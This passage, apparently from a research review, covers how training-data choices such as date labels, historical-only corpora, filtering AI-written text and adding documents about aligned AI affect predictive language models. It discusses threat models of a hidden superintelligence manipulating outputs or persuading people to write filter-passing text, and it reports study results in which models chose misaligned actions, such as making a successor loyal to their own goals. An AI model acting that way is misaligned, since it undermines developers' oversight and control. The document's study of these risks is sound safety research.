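$$\text{FAS}(P) = \max_{p \in R_{10}(P)} s(P, p)$$

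Fine-tuning raised the average score of the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, from 63.0 to 69.7, a relative gain of 10.6%. Two smaller models gained about 3 points each. The largest model reached only 65.1 when its training examples left out the reasoning, so most of its gain depended on learning to work toward a proposal in steps. It improved much more at anticipating methods (57.1 to 63.5) than at anticipating experimental details (55.6 to 56.7), and one of the smaller models got worse at anticipating experimental details.

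Graduate students with experience as reviewers also compared the fine-tuned model's proposals with proposals derived from published papers. Out of 60 pairs, the model's proposal won 25, lost 25 and tied 10. The three judges of each pair rarely all agreed, so this is only rough evidence of equal quality. The judges preferred the fine-tuned model's proposals more often than those the same model produced with prompting alone. A coding agent then carried out two of the proposals, and one of them, a new prompting method, improved accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 4.17%.

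Much of the forecasting performance may have come from the research question, because a language model had extracted it from the 2025 paper, with instructions not to reveal the paper's ideas. Before fine-tuning, the largest model scored 62.6 with the question alone and only 51.3 with the earlier papers alone. Someone who requests a paper from 2050 wouldn't have this help, because they don't know which questions people will be asking then.

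The score also favors mainstream ideas, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because a brilliant proposal that nobody pursued matches no later paper. Their results are good evidence that training on dated examples improves forecasts roughly a year ahead in one field. Their experiments don't test whether a date label would make a base model forecast a text instead of imitating one.

### Training only on the past

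A developer could leave all text written after some date out of the training data. A model trained only on text from before the age of powerful AI should assign a lower probability to a hidden superintelligence, which would let the user condition on less probable observations. If an earlier cutoff reduced the probability of a hidden AI from one in a thousand to one in a million, the user could keep a 99% chance of a natural world while conditioning on an observation with a probability of about one in 10,000 instead of about one in ten, a gain of 10 bits.

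Hubinger and colleagues would limit such a model to predicting up to the present, so it could not provide research from the future. They also warn that a model that takes its own existence into account might favor histories that lead to someone building it, even when the user asks for a history without AI.

Instructing a modern model to ignore what happened after a certain date is a poor substitute for changing its training data. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is connected to the question only through cause and effect. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found the results unconvincing. Depending on the model, up to 20% of the texts contained disclaimers, such as a statement that the writer did not know about something "as of 1914".

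Several groups have therefore trained models only on historical text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained talkie, the largest model that Luo and colleagues compare, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM from 54 billion tokens, nearly all from books in Harvard's libraries. Economic historians made the Ranke-4B family, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese with a knowledge cutoff.

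Luo and colleagues asked five of these models about events that happened before and after their cutoffs. The table gives the share of events for which a model added correct information that wasn't in the question.

| Model | Parameters | Text up to | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
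| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |

The good scores in the last column partly reflect how little the models know about anything. TimeCapsuleLLM could hardly describe events from its own period, so its perfect score for later events means almost nothing. The two largest models knew the most about the past and also leaked the most later knowledge. A better model might reveal leaks that a weaker one trained on the same text would not.

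Levine and colleagues found some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany in talkie, even though they had filtered its training data for anachronisms. Later text can get into the data through wrong dates or an editor's introduction to an old book. Modern software can also insert modern facts when transcribing scanned pages. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a misdated volume. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the model card for one version of GPT-1900, the standard version was trained on some data from after 1900.

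Post-training can also reintroduce modern influence. Levine and colleagues used one Claude model to judge talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, a smaller version of talkie wrote in numbered lists like those on a modern website. Luo and colleagues avoided much of this influence by allowing only answers made of words from a historical source passage, plus a short list of function words. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* calls training from scratch on old text the only method guaranteed to avoid anachronism, but given these leaks, that guarantee seems too strong for any large collection.

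Predictions from historical models can be checked against what actually happened, which is not yet possible for predictions about 2050. Levine and colleagues measured how improbable talkie found short descriptions of nearly 5,000 events. Events became more improbable to the model after its 1930 cutoff, particularly in the 1950s and 1960s, and then the improbability leveled off. One could also condition such a model on a date after its cutoff and compare its output with real text from that year.

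*Chronologic* suggests that this would be hard for talkie, which was only modestly good at matching the style of a decade within its own data. Its imitations of nineteenth-century style tended to sound too modern, probably because more of its training text came from later years. A developer may need date labels as well as a cutoff, because a cutoff doesn't teach a model to distinguish between the years before it.

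The most interesting test for superhuman output is whether a historical model can make a discovery that came after its training data. Levine and colleagues propose testing this with inventions and ideas such as a helicopter design from a 1935 patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. They also cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The GPT-1900 model card describes extra training on pre-1900 physics texts to prepare for a stage called "discovery RL", which is reinforcement learning aimed at making discoveries.

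Levine and colleagues report much more modest results. They showed their historical models some short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved a few, all with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests some grasp of inverse operations in a language that didn't exist in 1930, but it falls far short of inventing the computer.

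Training on old text alone also makes a model weaker. Levine and colleagues trained a second model on modern web text, with the same design and amount of computation as talkie, and it did better on average. Removing test questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Poor scans probably explain some of the rest, since models learned only 30% as efficiently from conventional machine transcriptions as from human ones. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

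A model that has never read about computers could not produce AI safety research. A cutoff at the end of 2021 would be more practical, because it would exclude nearly all AI-written text but keep most of modern science. However, the model would miss more new research each year. Hubinger and colleagues suggest collecting a dataset today that is rich enough to train good models far into the future.

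### Removing text that AI systems wrote

Filtering out AI-written text would let developers keep recent data. Hubinger and colleagues hope that a model trained this way would learn that AI systems exist but that their writing never appears in the data. The model would then predict what a human author would write, even if the prompt suggested an AI author.

They warn that this lesson fits the data only if the filter catches everything, and current detectors miss much of the AI-written text. The main detector in the web study by Visokay and colleagues missed more than a quarter of the AI-written English test texts. At its error rates, deleting every flagged English page would only reduce the AI share from 33% to about 13%.

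That reduces the prior odds of an AI author by a factor of 3.4, or less than 2 bits, which a moderately demanding prompt could easily outweigh. To bring the AI share below 1% with the same rate of false alarms, a detector would have to catch about 98% of the AI pages. The pages it missed would tend to be the ones that look most human, so the model could learn that AI authors write like people.

Even if a filter removed all AI-written text from the training data, the model might learn only that text in the usual chatbot style never appears, rather than that AI text never appears. Nobody understands generalization in these models well enough to predict which it would learn.

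Hubinger and colleagues think another objection may be fatal. A superintelligence could persuade people to write what it wants, and their text would pass the filter because humans wrote it. A harmless version of this already happens when a person writes about the 3-SAT algorithm that an AI found. At best, a filter can check who wrote the text, not where the ideas came from.

The filter could still make manipulation harder. Suppose a hidden AI could stage any text directly but could get people to write the desired text only a tenth of the time. In the simulation-risk formula, *s* would fall from 1 to 0.1, and the user could safely make the condition 3.3 bits less probable. This would help with modest requests but not with one whose natural probability is one in a million.

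### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

If developers can't keep a model from predicting AI authors, they can try to change how it predicts those authors will behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different descriptions of AI. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion of mostly higher-quality text.

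One model received the ordinary data. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, along with stories about evil machines, about 9% of the documents in the main training stage. Two more models received the ordinary data plus generated documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's generated documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well. These documents included news reports, research papers and science fiction.

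The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, it had to design its successor and could make the new system loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The generated documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 questions came from textbook chapters for which the researchers had generated no documents. The base models chose the misaligned action this often:

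| Training data | Questions with related documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. The documents about misaligned AI had a small effect on the related questions and none on the others. Removing discussion of AI helped, but less than adding documents about aligned AI. Tice and colleagues note that many of these documents show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model had read almost nothing about such decisions.

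All four models then went through the same post-training on example answers and preferences. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary data still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the questions with related documents, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about aligned AI. But the model trained on text about misaligned AI ended up better than the one trained on ordinary data, so a base model's predictions about AI don't simply carry over to the finished assistant. Tice and colleagues suggest that more examples of bad behavior early in training may make that behavior easier for post-training to target.

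Developers may not have to retrain a model from the beginning. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of base training led to a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. Adding them late used about a tenth as many generated tokens.

Average performance on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45% when the good examples were present throughout training, and to 47% when they came later. Some scores fell much further than the average. In the first version, the score on an easy science exam dropped from 85% to 74%, and the score on a test of everyday physical reasoning dropped from 66% to 55%. The researchers had the budget for only one training run per variant, so chance may account for part of these differences.

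The study supports the claim that a predictor's expectations about AI shape what it writes when it predicts an AI. The researchers used models of the same design and varied only the material about AI. Memorization can't easily explain the improvement on the textbook questions. However, the models only had to choose between two short actions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same model would write an honest 300-page textbook if it inferred that an AI was the author. Adding good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment after later training on harmful answers.

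The study shows that the AI a model predicts behaves better, but not that the model becomes less likely to predict an AI author. An extreme request can also still make a manipulative AI author likely, even if few AI authors are manipulative. Suppose good examples reduce the share of AI authors that a model predicts to be manipulative from 1% to 0.2%, and a manipulator is 1,000 times as likely as another AI to produce the requested text. The chance that an AI author of that text is manipulative then falls from 91% to 67%, an improvement that a user shouldn't rely on.

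Adding these documents also conflicts with removing AI-written text from the training data, because language models generated all of them. A developer who wanted to do both would need people to write the documents, and even the late version used 500 million tokens, about as much text as 4,000 novels.
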